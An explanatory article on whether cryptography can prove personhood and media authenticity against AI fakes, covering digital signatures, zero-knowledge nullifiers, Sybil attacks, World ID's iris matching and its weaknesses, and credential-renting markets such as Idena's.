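# Can cryptography prove personhood and authenticity in a world of AI fakes?

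## What a digital signature proves and what it assumes

Proof of personhood and signed media both use cryptography to establish what is real online. A proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has not already registered. Signed media are photographs, videos and recordings that carry a checkable record of their origin and edits. Interest in both has grown as AI systems have become able to produce faces, voices, text and online behaviour that people struggle to tell from the real thing.

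The case for using cryptography to prove personhood and authenticity rests on the claim that AI can fake how something looks but cannot forge a digital signature. Systems such as World ID apply this claim to people. World ID enrols people by scanning their irises and lets them prove later that they enrolled. Content Credentials apply the claim to media. They are signed records that cameras and editing programs attach to files under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). How far the claim holds depends on what a signature is, and readers can work out a very small one by hand.

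### Signing a four-pixel photograph

Suppose a camera takes a four-pixel photograph with brightness values of 200, 13, 94 and 60. The camera first computes a hash, a short number that stands in for the whole file. In this toy version, the hash is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by 33. The sum is 367, so the hash is 4.

The camera also has a key pair. The secret key, which never leaves the camera, is the number 7. The public key, which anyone may have, is the pair of numbers 3 and 33. To sign, the camera raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The hash is 4, and 4 to the power of 7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The digital signature is 16, and it accompanies the photograph.

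A viewer checks the signature, 16, with the public key by cubing it and dividing by 33. Sixteen cubed is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. The viewer then hashes the pixels, also gets 4, and accepts the photograph.

Now someone brightens the third pixel from 94 to 95. The hash of the altered picture is 5, but the signature still yields 4, so the check fails. To pass the check, the forger needs a signature that yields 5, and the efficient way to find one is to use the secret key.

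This is the RSA signature scheme with very small numbers and without the padding that real versions add. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the secret key in a minute. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 20. The secret key is 7 because tripling it gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them. Many newer systems use elliptic-curve signatures, which depend on a different hard problem.

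The toy hash is bad because brightening one pixel by one step and darkening another by one step leaves the hash at 4, so the old signature is still valid for the altered picture. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs, and nobody has published two different files with the same output.

A successful check therefore shows that the signer had the secret key and that the file has not changed since it was signed. It doesn't show whose key it was, so an authority can issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to, say, a particular camera maker. The viewer's software checks the certificate with the authority's own public key, which it takes from a built-in list, so the result depends on somebody's choice of which authorities to trust. If a thief copies the secret key, the authority can revoke (withdraw) the certificate.

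### Proving something without showing it

A photographer may be happy for a signature to be traced to a camera, but people who want to prove they are human often want to reveal nothing else. An ordinary signature shows which key made it. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by proving that a statement is true without disclosing anything more.

An example without computers shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Ana has a red ball and a green ball, identical apart from colour, and Ben is colour-blind. Ben holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Digital versions use arithmetic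 instead of hidden swaps, and many use a hash to choose the challenges, so that the whole proof fits in one message.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sketches how this would work for people. An issuer checks people at enrolment and keeps a list of public keys, to which each person can add exactly one. The holder can later prove to a website that they have a secret key matching some key on the list, without revealing which. The holder's device also computes a nullifier, a code derived from the holder's secret and the website's name. A second registration at the same site produces the same code, but codes from different sites cannot be matched.

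### Two things AI cannot do

Adler and colleagues make the most explicit case that such a credential would still work against capable AI. They say it relies on AI systems being unable to pass convincingly as people offline and unable to get past state-of-the-art cryptography.

The offline deficit protects enrolment, which requires someone to turn up in person or hold a document, such as a passport, that took in-person steps to get. A selfie with a driving licence is not enough because, as Adler and colleagues point out, AI tools can already fake one. The cryptographic deficit protects every later use of the credential, when no official is looking and the website receives only numbers. Together, the two deficits are meant to guarantee that only people get credentials and that nobody can counterfeit one.

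That is a decent argument, but between enrolment and use the secret key sits on a phone, whose owner can lend it, sell access to it or lose it. An AI system can therefore operate an account with a willing person's credential without overcoming either deficit. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service sets no limit on how often one credential can be used. They give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI agent to run a scam. They reply that a per-person limit leaves the scammer with one profile instead of thousands. Such a limit works against fraud that needs many profiles, but it does much less for a victim whom one convincing profile can fool.

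Signed photographs have a similar gap. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a good print of an AI-generated image, the camera will produce a valid signature. The key is the right one and the file is unaltered, but the scene never happened. In general, a valid signature shows that someone or something used a key, but not who used it or whether the signed content is true. Every system of this kind has to fill that gap with non-mathematical measures, such as scanners, tamper-resistant chips, inspections and penalties.

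### One person, a million keys

Even if nobody ever lent or stole a key, signatures would not show how many people are behind them. Key pairs are free to make, and one person can generate a million of them in a morning, all of which will produce valid signatures. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many to gain votes, money or influence. Adler and colleagues cite the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, which drew nearly 18 million bot-generated comments.

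*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a large open network cannot in practice stop one participant from posing as many. This holds even if messages always arrive and nobody can break the cryptography. The paper's short proofs cover the obvious defences.

One way to limit fake identities is to make each newcomer complete a task that takes resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest member can then pass as a thousand members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine and create an unlimited number of identities.

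Another approach is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If ten vouchers are enough for admission, ten colluding attackers can admit as many invented members as they like. If members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a lone attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of ten, creating up to 1,000 false identities in a network of 10,000 honest members.

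To prevent these attacks, everyone would need nearly equal resources, the system would have to test every identity at the same moment, and each identity would need more people to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur concluded that no large system can meet these conditions, which is hard to dispute, and AI has made the condition of equal resources even harder to meet. On the ordinary web, the scarce resource was largely human effort, which Adler and colleagues note used to limit deceptive campaigns.

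Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. Yu and colleagues (2008), in *SybilGuard*, used the structure of social networks to limit the influence of false identities, but not to eliminate them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach with the potential to eliminate the problem completely, but notes that the authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for doing so. Iris scanners and passport checks are meant to provide that method.

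Douceur also warned about authorities that nobody recognises as such. A network that counts internet addresses relies on whoever assigns them, and a change made to that process for unrelated reasons can ruin the defence. Similarly, websites treated phone numbers as roughly one per person until virtual numbers became easy to get.

### What the AI laboratories found in 2026

In 2024, the second deficit, that AI cannot defeat strong cryptography, looked like the safer assumption of the two. Adler and colleagues supported it by arguing in a footnote that cryptography relies on hard mathematical problems, some of which neither people nor AI systems have a known efficient method for solving. That does not rule out a method that has yet to be discovered.

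On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the findings make attacks practical or only speed up attacks that remain impractical.

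The companies did say that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. These replacement algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The main ones are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

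Statements from government agencies support the outline. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the release alongside early reactions. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerns algorithms now in use. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms either, and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

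Cryptographers have tried to infer the rest from the NSA's advisory, which told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. According to Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, the examples included smaller elliptic curves, the EdDSA signature family, and pairing-based cryptography, a branch of elliptic-curve methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the widely used 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys, and the list would look much the same with or without a new attack. Garrett adds that the agency usually approves one algorithm per family, and that leaving the others out does not mark them as insecure. Hurst seems right about the list, so Valsorda's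 conclusion remains an informed guess.

This concerns C2PA and World ID only indirectly. The 2024 versions of C2PA's specification allowed RSA signatures, elliptic-curve signatures on 256-bit and larger curves, and a form of EdDSA. World ID launched in 2023 on an open protocol called Semaphore, whose zero-knowledge proofs use pairing-based cryptography. None of these is a post-quantum scheme, and several belong to families on the NSA's checklist. That does not mean the new findings affect any of them, and either project may have changed its choices since. C2PA could switch more easily because it could adopt ML-DSA, although cameras already sold would need new keys and software able to use them. NIST's post-quantum standards cover signatures and key agreement but not zero-knowledge proofs, so a personhood system would need a scheme from outside those standards, most likely proofs built from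 hash functions.

"Post-quantum" isn't a guarantee either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and that anyone can confirm it, because the code recovers secret keys and signs messages of the tester's choosing. ML-DSA has held up so far. But a claim about the second deficit now needs to name the algorithm and the date, and it is better stated as "nobody has broken this one yet" than as something AI cannot do.

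### If a signature scheme breaks

In the four-pixel photograph example, anyone who factors 33 and recovers the secret key can sign any picture, including one dated years before the break. The original photograph is still genuine and its signature of 16 still passes the check, but the signature is no longer evidence that the photograph is genuine, because forgeries pass too. Revoking the certificate does not help much, since it rejects the real pictures along with the fakes.

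An independent timestamp does help. If a second authority uses a sound scheme to sign the photograph's hash and the current date before anyone can exploit the break, a later forger cannot produce an equally early timestamp for a new fake. An archive could protect millions of old files this way, provided that the hash function also remains secure. Files that nobody re-stamps in time lose their protection, and the archive cannot know how long it has while discoveries stay secret.

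Credentials are easier to replace, because an issuer can cancel them all and enrol everyone again. Until it does, the damage depends on which part has failed. An attacker who has the issuer's signing key can create credentials for people who don't exist. If a flaw lets false zero-knowledge proofs pass, an attacker needs no credential and can present a new nullifier each time, which makes unlimited Sybil attacks possible again.

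Re-enrolment cannot restore the lost privacy. In the design Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer's list consists of public keys. An attacker who can derive the secret keys from them can recompute each holder's nullifier for every website, match these against the nullifiers the websites stored, and link the holder's supposedly separate accounts going back years. A list containing only hashes of the secrets would prevent this as long as the hash function remains secure.

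## How a person can prove they are human without giving a name

A personhood credential has to limit people to one each without tracking them. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for this. The first, *credential limits*, is that an issuer gives at most one credential to each eligible person. The second, *unlinkable pseudonymity*, is that the holder uses a pseudonym at each service that works only there, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Passport offices already limit people to one passport each, and anyone can make a new key pair for every website.

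The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so someone who qualifies with four issuers can hold four credentials. Adler and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that unlimited credentials would bring back the Sybil problem and a single issuer for everyone would concentrate risk in one body. Having several issuers lets people choose whether to rely on a government document, a biometric scan or their social connections, while still capping the total number of credentials. However, a website that accepts four issuers must expect up to four accounts per person. This is a minor problem for keeping out spam but a serious one for a vote or a cash handout, where the organisers would probably want to accept only one issuer.

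World ID is a working system of this kind. Suppose a new user, Ines, wants to enrol.

### From an eye to an iris code

Ines goes to an Orb, World's iris-scanning station, which checks that she is a live person and photographs both her irises in infrared. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an earlier World whitepaper, describes how software turns each picture into a string of bits called an iris code. The software finds the iris, marks any eyelashes covering it, and unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle. It then passes small wave-shaped filters over a grid of points and records two bits for each filter response. In the deployed system, the code has 12,800 bits and comes with a mask that marks which bits are usable, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024).

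Two photographs of the same eye never produce quite the same code, so the system can't simply look for an identical one. It calculates the fractional Hamming distance, which is the share of usable bits that differ. For codes A and B with masks M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub>:

HD = |(A ⊕ B) ∧ M<sub>A</sub> ∧ M<sub>B</sub>| ÷ |M<sub>A</sub> ∧ M<sub>B</sub>|

Here ⊕ marks the positions where the codes differ, ∧ keeps only the positions that both masks allow, and the bars count the positions that remain. For example, if the ten-bit codes are 1011001011 and 1001001110 and eyelashes hide the last two positions, eight bits are usable. Of these, the third and the eighth differ, so the distance is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25.

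Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two random codes would. The software compares the codes at 31 slightly different rotations, in case Ines tilted her head, and keeps the closest result, which lowers the average fraction of differing bits for strangers to about 0.45. For two scans of the same eye on different occasions, the fraction is usually near 0.2. World's whitepaper puts the chance of two strangers falling below 0.38 at about 1 in 6 million. The system declares a match when the fraction is below a threshold between the typical values for strangers and for the same eye.

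### The chance of a wrongful refusal

Ines has never enrolled, so her risk is that a stranger's code happens to fall under the threshold. Let f be the chance of this in one comparison and N the number of people already enrolled. She gets through one comparison with probability 1 − f and through all of them with probability (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. The system therefore wrongly refuses her with probability

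1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>

World's whitepaper gives f as 1 in 40 trillion. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023), Daugman, who invented the iris code, gives about 1 in 10 billion for a single eye at a threshold of 0.29. The table shows Ines's chance of a wrongful refusal at each rate.

| False-match rate per comparison | 18 million enrolled | 8 billion enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
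| 1 in 40 trillion (World's published rate) | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion (Daugman's rate for one eye) | 1 in 560 | 55 in 100 |

At World's error rate, the system would wrongly reject about four people by the time it had enrolled 18 million, and about 800,000 by the time it had enrolled 8 billion.

World's published tests are far too small to confirm that rate. The whitepaper reports no errors in 2.5 million image pairs from 303 people, but that result would be likely whether the true rate was 1 in 10 million or 1 in 40 trillion. *IRIS Performance Card*, World's report on its matching software, includes a test of Orb images from 98 people and gives results at a false-match rate of 1 in a million. The real rate must be well below that, because at 1 in a million a new user today would falsely match 18 existing users on average, and hardly anyone could enrol.

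Better evidence comes from NIST, which made 1.2 trillion comparisons of iris codes between two populations that shared no members. At a threshold of 0.28, it measured a false match rate of 1 in 40 billion, while Daugman's theory had predicted 1 in 92 billion. NIST did not use World's codes or cameras, but the rough agreement between measurement and theory makes very low rates believable.

The simplest way to lower f is to refuse someone only if both eyes match an earlier enrolment. A person's two irises are almost independent, so this rule squares f, and Daugman's 1 in 10 billion becomes 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But it also helps cheats, who then need only one eye to go unrecognised. In World's early worst-case estimate, a single eye fails to match its own earlier scan 0.5% of the time. About 1% of repeat enrolments would then succeed under the both-eyes rule, however many people are on the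 list. According to WorldDAO's copy of the whitepaper, enrolling billions requires this rule. Bloemen and colleagues, however, describe the second eye as extra protection against missed duplicates, which would make more sense if one matching eye were enough for a refusal. It is therefore unclear which rule World applies.

An operator can also tighten the threshold as the list grows. Daugman calculates that, below about 0.31, lowering the threshold by another 0.01 cuts false matches nearly tenfold, while missed duplicates rise only slowly. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* calls it a common error to multiply a fixed false match rate by the size of the database. The 55% in the table would therefore apply if nobody adjusted anything.

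The rate also differs between groups of people, because some irises have less random detail than others. Daugman puts the range at about 225 to 265 bits of randomness, with a West African sample near the bottom at 228. At a threshold of 0.28, Daugman's figures imply a false-match rate nearly sixty times higher at the bottom of the range than at the top. An average f would not show this difference, and groups with less random detail in their irises would be wrongly refused more often.

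### Comparing codes that nobody can read

A central database of iris codes would be an obvious target for thieves and governments, so World splits each code among several operators. In the three-party design of Bloemen and colleagues, the Orb turns each bit into three random-looking numbers whose sum leaves that bit as the remainder when divided by 65,536. For example, a 1 might become 20,000, 50,000 and 61,073, which add up to 131,073 and leave a remainder of 1. An operator who holds only one of the three numbers learns nothing about the bit.

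The operators still have to calculate distances. To do this efficiently, the system stores a usable bit as 1 or −1 and a masked bit as 0. It multiplies two codes position by position and adds up the results, so each agreement adds 1 and each disagreement subtracts 1. In the ten-bit example, six agreements and two disagreements give 4. The distance is (8 − 4) ÷ 16, which is 0.25 again. When the operators compute these sums on the split numbers, checking one code against a million others takes about 2 megabytes of traffic instead of 3 gigabytes. Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion comparisons a second with eight high-end graphics processors per operator. At that speed, checking both of Ines's eyes at all 31 rotations would take about a quarter of a second against 18 million people and about two minutes against 8 billion.

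The privacy guarantee requires an honest majority, because two of the three operators could collude to rebuild the codes. It also assumes that all three follow the protocol. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the system's operators are the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the technology, runs a node. Collusion looks unlikely given the institutions involved, but the mathematics does not rule it out.

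### The key, the proof and the nullifier

Ines's phone makes a key pair, and once her iris scan passes the duplicate check, her public key goes into a public registry. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes this arrangement for an earlier version of the system, and the current version keeps the basic idea.

Some weeks later she joins a forum that admits only World ID holders. Her phone has to prove that she is in the registry without revealing which record is hers. The registry is a hash tree, in which software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one number is left. This number, called the root, is public. With 18 million records, 25 rounds of hashing connect any record to the root. World ID's published code takes the user's public keys, the path from her record to the root and a private key as inputs to the proof.

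The forum also needs to know whether she has joined before, which is the nullifier's job. In its simplest form:

nullifier = hash(secret, service)

In a toy version, every service has a number. The user's phone raises that number to the power of the user's secret, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Ines's secret is 7 and the forum's number is 5. Five to the power of 7 is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 17. A polling site has the number 10, and 10 to the power of 7 leaves 14. If the forum and the polling site compare records, they can't tell that the same person produced the 17 and the 14. If Ines tries to open a second forum account, her phone gets 17 again, which the forum already has on file.

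With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, but a real secret has far too many possible values for that. Ines also can't make up a nullifier, such as 9, because it would fail the check. Her phone's zero-knowledge proof must show that the nullifier came from the secret behind a registered record, as 17 did.

World ID ties the code, or nullifier, to an action as well as a service. Nethermind's developer guide, *Nullifier Tracking*, explains that a person's nullifier stays the same when they repeat an action but differs between actions. A polling site can therefore run two polls and stop double voting in each without being able to match voters across them.

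### What changed in version 4.0

The current protocol is World ID 4.0, released in April 2026. The project's code repository, Worldcoin's *World ID*, still listed it as the latest major version in May. Earlier versions tied the credential to one device, so losing the phone could mean losing the credential. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes a move to accounts that work across several devices. Coinlive reported that each person now has a registry record that can list several keys. The holder can replace or revoke a key and appoint a recovery agent in case they lose them all.

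If the nullifier depended on a key, Ines could replace her key and join the forum again as a new person, so it has to depend on something that stays the same when her keys change. World ID's code now produces the nullifier with the help of a network of servers, using a technique called an oblivious pseudorandom function. Ines's phone disguises its input, the servers apply their own secret key, and the phone removes the disguise from the result. The servers never see the undisguised input. The result is still a keyed hash, and hash(secret, service) is still a fair summary, but the servers now hold part of the secret. This helps protect Ines against a thief who steals only her key, but she also has to trust the servers' operators.

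The same code uses EdDSA keys and Groth16, a pairing-based proof system, so version 4.0 still relies on the kinds of cryptography on the NSA's checklist.

### Starting from a government document

Governments have already done much of what the Orb does. Every EU member state must offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, and each wallet holds a state-signed record that must be unique to its owner. Showing that record to every website would let the sites link a person's visits, and each site would first have to register with the authorities. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes putting a single registered issuer between the wallet and the websites to avoid both problems. The wallet proves to the issuer that it holds a valid record, and the issuer signs a batch of anonymous tokens. The browser then uses up one token each time it starts a session at a participating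 site.

The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them. To see how, take the toy RSA key from the four-pixel photograph, with public key 3 and 33 and secret key 7. Ines's browser picks a random token, 5, and a blinding number, 2. It cubes the 2 to get 8, multiplies by the token to get 40, and sends the issuer the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The issuer raises that to the power of its secret key, divides by 33 again, and returns the remainder, 28. The browser halves this to get 14. Fourteen cubed is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so 14 is a valid signature on the token. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, which could have belonged to a different token if the blinding number had been different. Even if it later compares records with the website, it can't recognise the 5 and the 14.

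Porcelli limits how many visitors one person can appear to be. If each issuer i gives out k<sub>i</sub> tokens per period, the limit on a site is the sum of k<sub>i</sub> over all the issuers that the site accepts. With one issuer the limit is k, and Porcelli's ideal is k = 1. But in the version that could run on the coming wallets, k is also the number of sessions a person can open across the whole web, unless the browser reuses tokens, which makes its visits linkable. An issuer that wants people to be able to open 500 sessions a month must set k to 500. That limit would slow down a crawler, but it would be useless for a poll because one person could spend all 500 tokens there.

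Even that limit holds only if every accepted issuer is honest and each person has only one pseudonym with each issuer. Porcelli acknowledges that today's wallets don't meet the second condition, because a user can delete a pseudonym and get another with a fresh supply of tokens. A site also can't use the tokens to recognise a troublemaker who comes back, as it could with a nullifier.

Porcelli's planned final design would fix these faults by having the wallet prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid record and derive a separate pseudonym for each site. This is roughly World ID's nullifier with a state record in place of the iris. The wallets can't do this yet, because the published proof system reveals at least one attribute from the record and the technical specifications leave out pseudonyms. In the meantime, a state that ran the issuer or obtained its records would know who collects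 tokens and how often, but not where they use them. It could also cut someone off by revoking their record, though they could still use their current tokens until those expired.

### What the formal theory proves

Cryptographers have also begun to define general goals for such systems. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest that someone is unique. These credentials can also include basic attributes such as age. People issue relationship credentials to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world dealings.

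The framework defines security through ideal functionalities, which are imaginary, perfectly trustworthy parties that do the whole job themselves and reveal only what they should. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more against it than against the imaginary party. Choudhuri and colleagues define functionalities for resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts. They give efficient protocols that meet these definitions by combining the two credentials with zero-knowledge proofs.

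This is useful because it replaces a list of hoped-for properties with a definition that a protocol can fail to meet. But the framework relies on trusted authorities to ensure uniqueness. If an authority enrols someone twice, the protocol will protect both identities. Relationship credentials don't obviously help, given what Douceur showed about vouching. The proofs therefore cover what happens after enrolment and don't change the figures in the false-match table.

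### What World's partners actually check

By April 2026, World had verified more than 18 million people in 160 countries by its own count, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?*. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of World ID verification: a selfie, a government document or an iris scan at an Orb. Each service chooses the level it requires. AI tools can already fake selfies, so readers need to know which level was used to judge how much to trust a "verified with World ID" label.

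Zoom plans to use World ID to verify people on video calls and guard against deepfake impersonation, Axios reported in April. The proof described above would show that an enrolled person is on the call, but not that this person is the colleague whose face is on the screen, since a fraudster running a deepfake can have a genuine World ID. To catch such a fraudster, the service also has to match the face on the call to the person who enrolled. Docusign is testing a similar check that a real human, not a bot or a hijacked account, is signing a document.

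For AI agents, the aim is to tie a program to a person who is responsible for it. The identity company Okta is building a product called Human Principal to let services verify the person behind an agent's action and apply their rules to that person. World ID is due to be one of the first ways to supply the proof. In its announcement on Business Wire, World mentions rate limits per human and free trials that are harder to abuse. If one person runs fifty agents, a service could give them a shared allowance. The service would know that a verified person is behind the agents, but not whether that person has read what they are sending.

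The announcement also promises a proof that works across products, so people don't have to verify themselves repeatedly. This is convenient but hard to reconcile with unlinkable pseudonymity. If the products all receive the same identifier for Ines, they can link her activity even if World ID keeps her nullifiers separate.

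## Spoofed scans, rented keys and people left out

World ID's proofs depend on a single scan at enrolment and on the enrolled person still controlling the key. In July 2023, as the project launched, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin named four risks in his essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* Stored scans might reveal things about people (privacy), and some people can't reach or use an Orb scanner (accessibility). Outsiders can't check that an Orb has no back door, so they have to trust its maker (centralization). Thieves can hack phones, people can be forced to enrol for someone else, and a good fake might fool the scanner (security).

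Buterin also compared three ways of checking that someone is a real person and concluded that no ideal method exists. Purpose-built scanners such as the Orb are harder to fool than ordinary phone cameras, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Phones let almost anyone take part. Vouching by acquaintances needs no scanner, but it exposes who knows whom and disadvantages people with few connections.

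### Fooling the scanner or controlling it

To get a second World ID, a cheat needs an iris that the system hasn't seen. They could show the Orb a fake, such as a printed eye or a patterned contact lens. Someone who controls an Orb may not need an eye at all, because the duplicate check rejects only iris codes that resemble an earlier one. A made-up code would pass, so a corrupt Orb could keep registering people who don't exist unless another safeguard caught it.

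Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* argues that iris scanners are vulnerable to simple fakes. It cites a smartphone scanner that attackers fooled within a year of its 2016 launch, using a photograph of the owner's eye and a contact lens. This is weak evidence against the Orb, which has thermal sensors and tamper monitoring. But someone cheating an Orb can use any convincing iris that is new to the system, whereas the phone's attackers had to copy the owner's eye. World conceded in an early whitepaper that "the Orb may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors".

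World's plans for wider access could make this harder to prevent. Fortune (2025) reported that Tools for Humanity intended to place self-serve Orbs with major retailers. This would help people who live far from a staffed site but remove the attendant who might notice a strange contact lens or a companion giving instructions.

Two audits of World's software found faults, but neither establishes how well the Orb resists fake eyes. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023) lists twelve issues from a six-week review. The only high-severity one, since fixed, was a set of memory-safety flaws in a barcode-reading library, a type of flaw that can sometimes let a malicious barcode crash a program or take it over. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling, limited data collection* reports that the review mainly tested claims about data handling and found that the iris code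 was the only personal information to leave the Orb. The full report, Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin Orb Security Assessment* (2024), says its findings should not be treated as a complete list of flaws.

Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) covers the proof circuit for splitting iris codes among operators. It reports that the calculation lacked a check on one number, which allowed a person to sign up multiple times without using a fake eye.

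If the registry recorded which Orb enrolled each person, World could cancel every enrolment from a compromised Orb. If that Orb had enrolled 3,000 real people and 500 invented ones, all 3,000 real people would have to enrol again. The same record would also show roughly where each of them had been scanned.

Government documents are vulnerable too. Buterin (2025) notes in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* that hackers could break into a passport issuer, or that a hostile intelligence agency could print millions of false identities.

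### The puppeteers of Idena

A cheat can also pay real people instead of faking eyes. The best evidence on this comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give each verified person one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, everyone took the same test at the same moment. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, and in each they had to pick the arrangement of photographs that made a sensible story. A very quick person might manage two accounts, or very rarely three. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the study period, August 2019 to May 2022.

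Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the secret key could withdraw the locked earnings after the sale and leave the buyer with an unverified account.

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that operators on Idena then recruited people to pass the tests and kept control of their accounts, a practice the study calls puppeteering. Some recruits never saw their secret keys, and others had them but didn't know what they were for. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they have little reason to exaggerate how badly it failed.

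From March 2021, Idena accounts could openly join a pool, whose operator collected the rewards and ran the software without needing the members' secret keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues used Idena's public transaction record to examine all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operator held the keys anyway, such as many accounts acting at the same time or one right after another, and rewards flowing to the operator and then to an exchange. With minor exceptions, all 31 pools showed every sign. From payments between pools, the researchers inferred that some shared an operator, and so counted 23 separate entities.

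| Idena in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 23 entities behind the largest pools | at least 40% | 48% |
| The three largest of those entities | 19% | 24% |
| People running their own single accounts | 27% | 18% |

The 40% figure is a solid estimate of the share of accounts whose keys an operator could access. It is less certain how many of the account holders were puppets, because someone can knowingly hand a key to a service they trust. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that such services would have advertised and some customers would have complained or sued, but they found no ads, complaints or lawsuits. Operators in Russia and Indonesia who controlled about 14% of accounts said they paid people to take the tests. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children apparently taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them. The study left out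 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts, so the share under outside control may well be higher.

The business was profitable because the rewards far exceeded local wages. An account earned a median of $14 per round for about fifteen minutes' work. At the study's estimate of the Russian median wage, $2.18 an hour, that work would cost about 55 cents, so an operator paying that rate could keep more than $13 per account each round before other costs.

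World ID has had at least the beginnings of a similar market. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering World App verifications, with credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. According to another report, a World ID allegedly sold for $30. These reports are second-hand and don't show how large the market was, but they describe outright sales, which Idena had largely suppressed before puppeteering took over.

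### What a rented vote costs

Renting n credentials at price p costs an attacker np, so the attack is profitable when the expected gain exceeds np. Suppose 100,000 people vote in an online poll and the attacker's side is losing by 4,000 votes. Winning takes 4,001 extra votes, which cost $120,030 at the alleged price of $30 each. That is probably too much to spend on a forum's choice of logo, but someone might spend it if the poll decided who received a $10 million grant.

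Votes of the second kind already take place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on how to run shared software and spend shared cryptocurrency. DAO treasuries together hold more than $8 billion. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies voting rules meant to limit the power of rich members. Under quadratic voting, an account with w tokens gets √w votes, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes. If the owner spreads them evenly over 100 accounts, each account has 100 tokens and gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. In general, splitting w tokens evenly over n accounts gives √(nw) votes.

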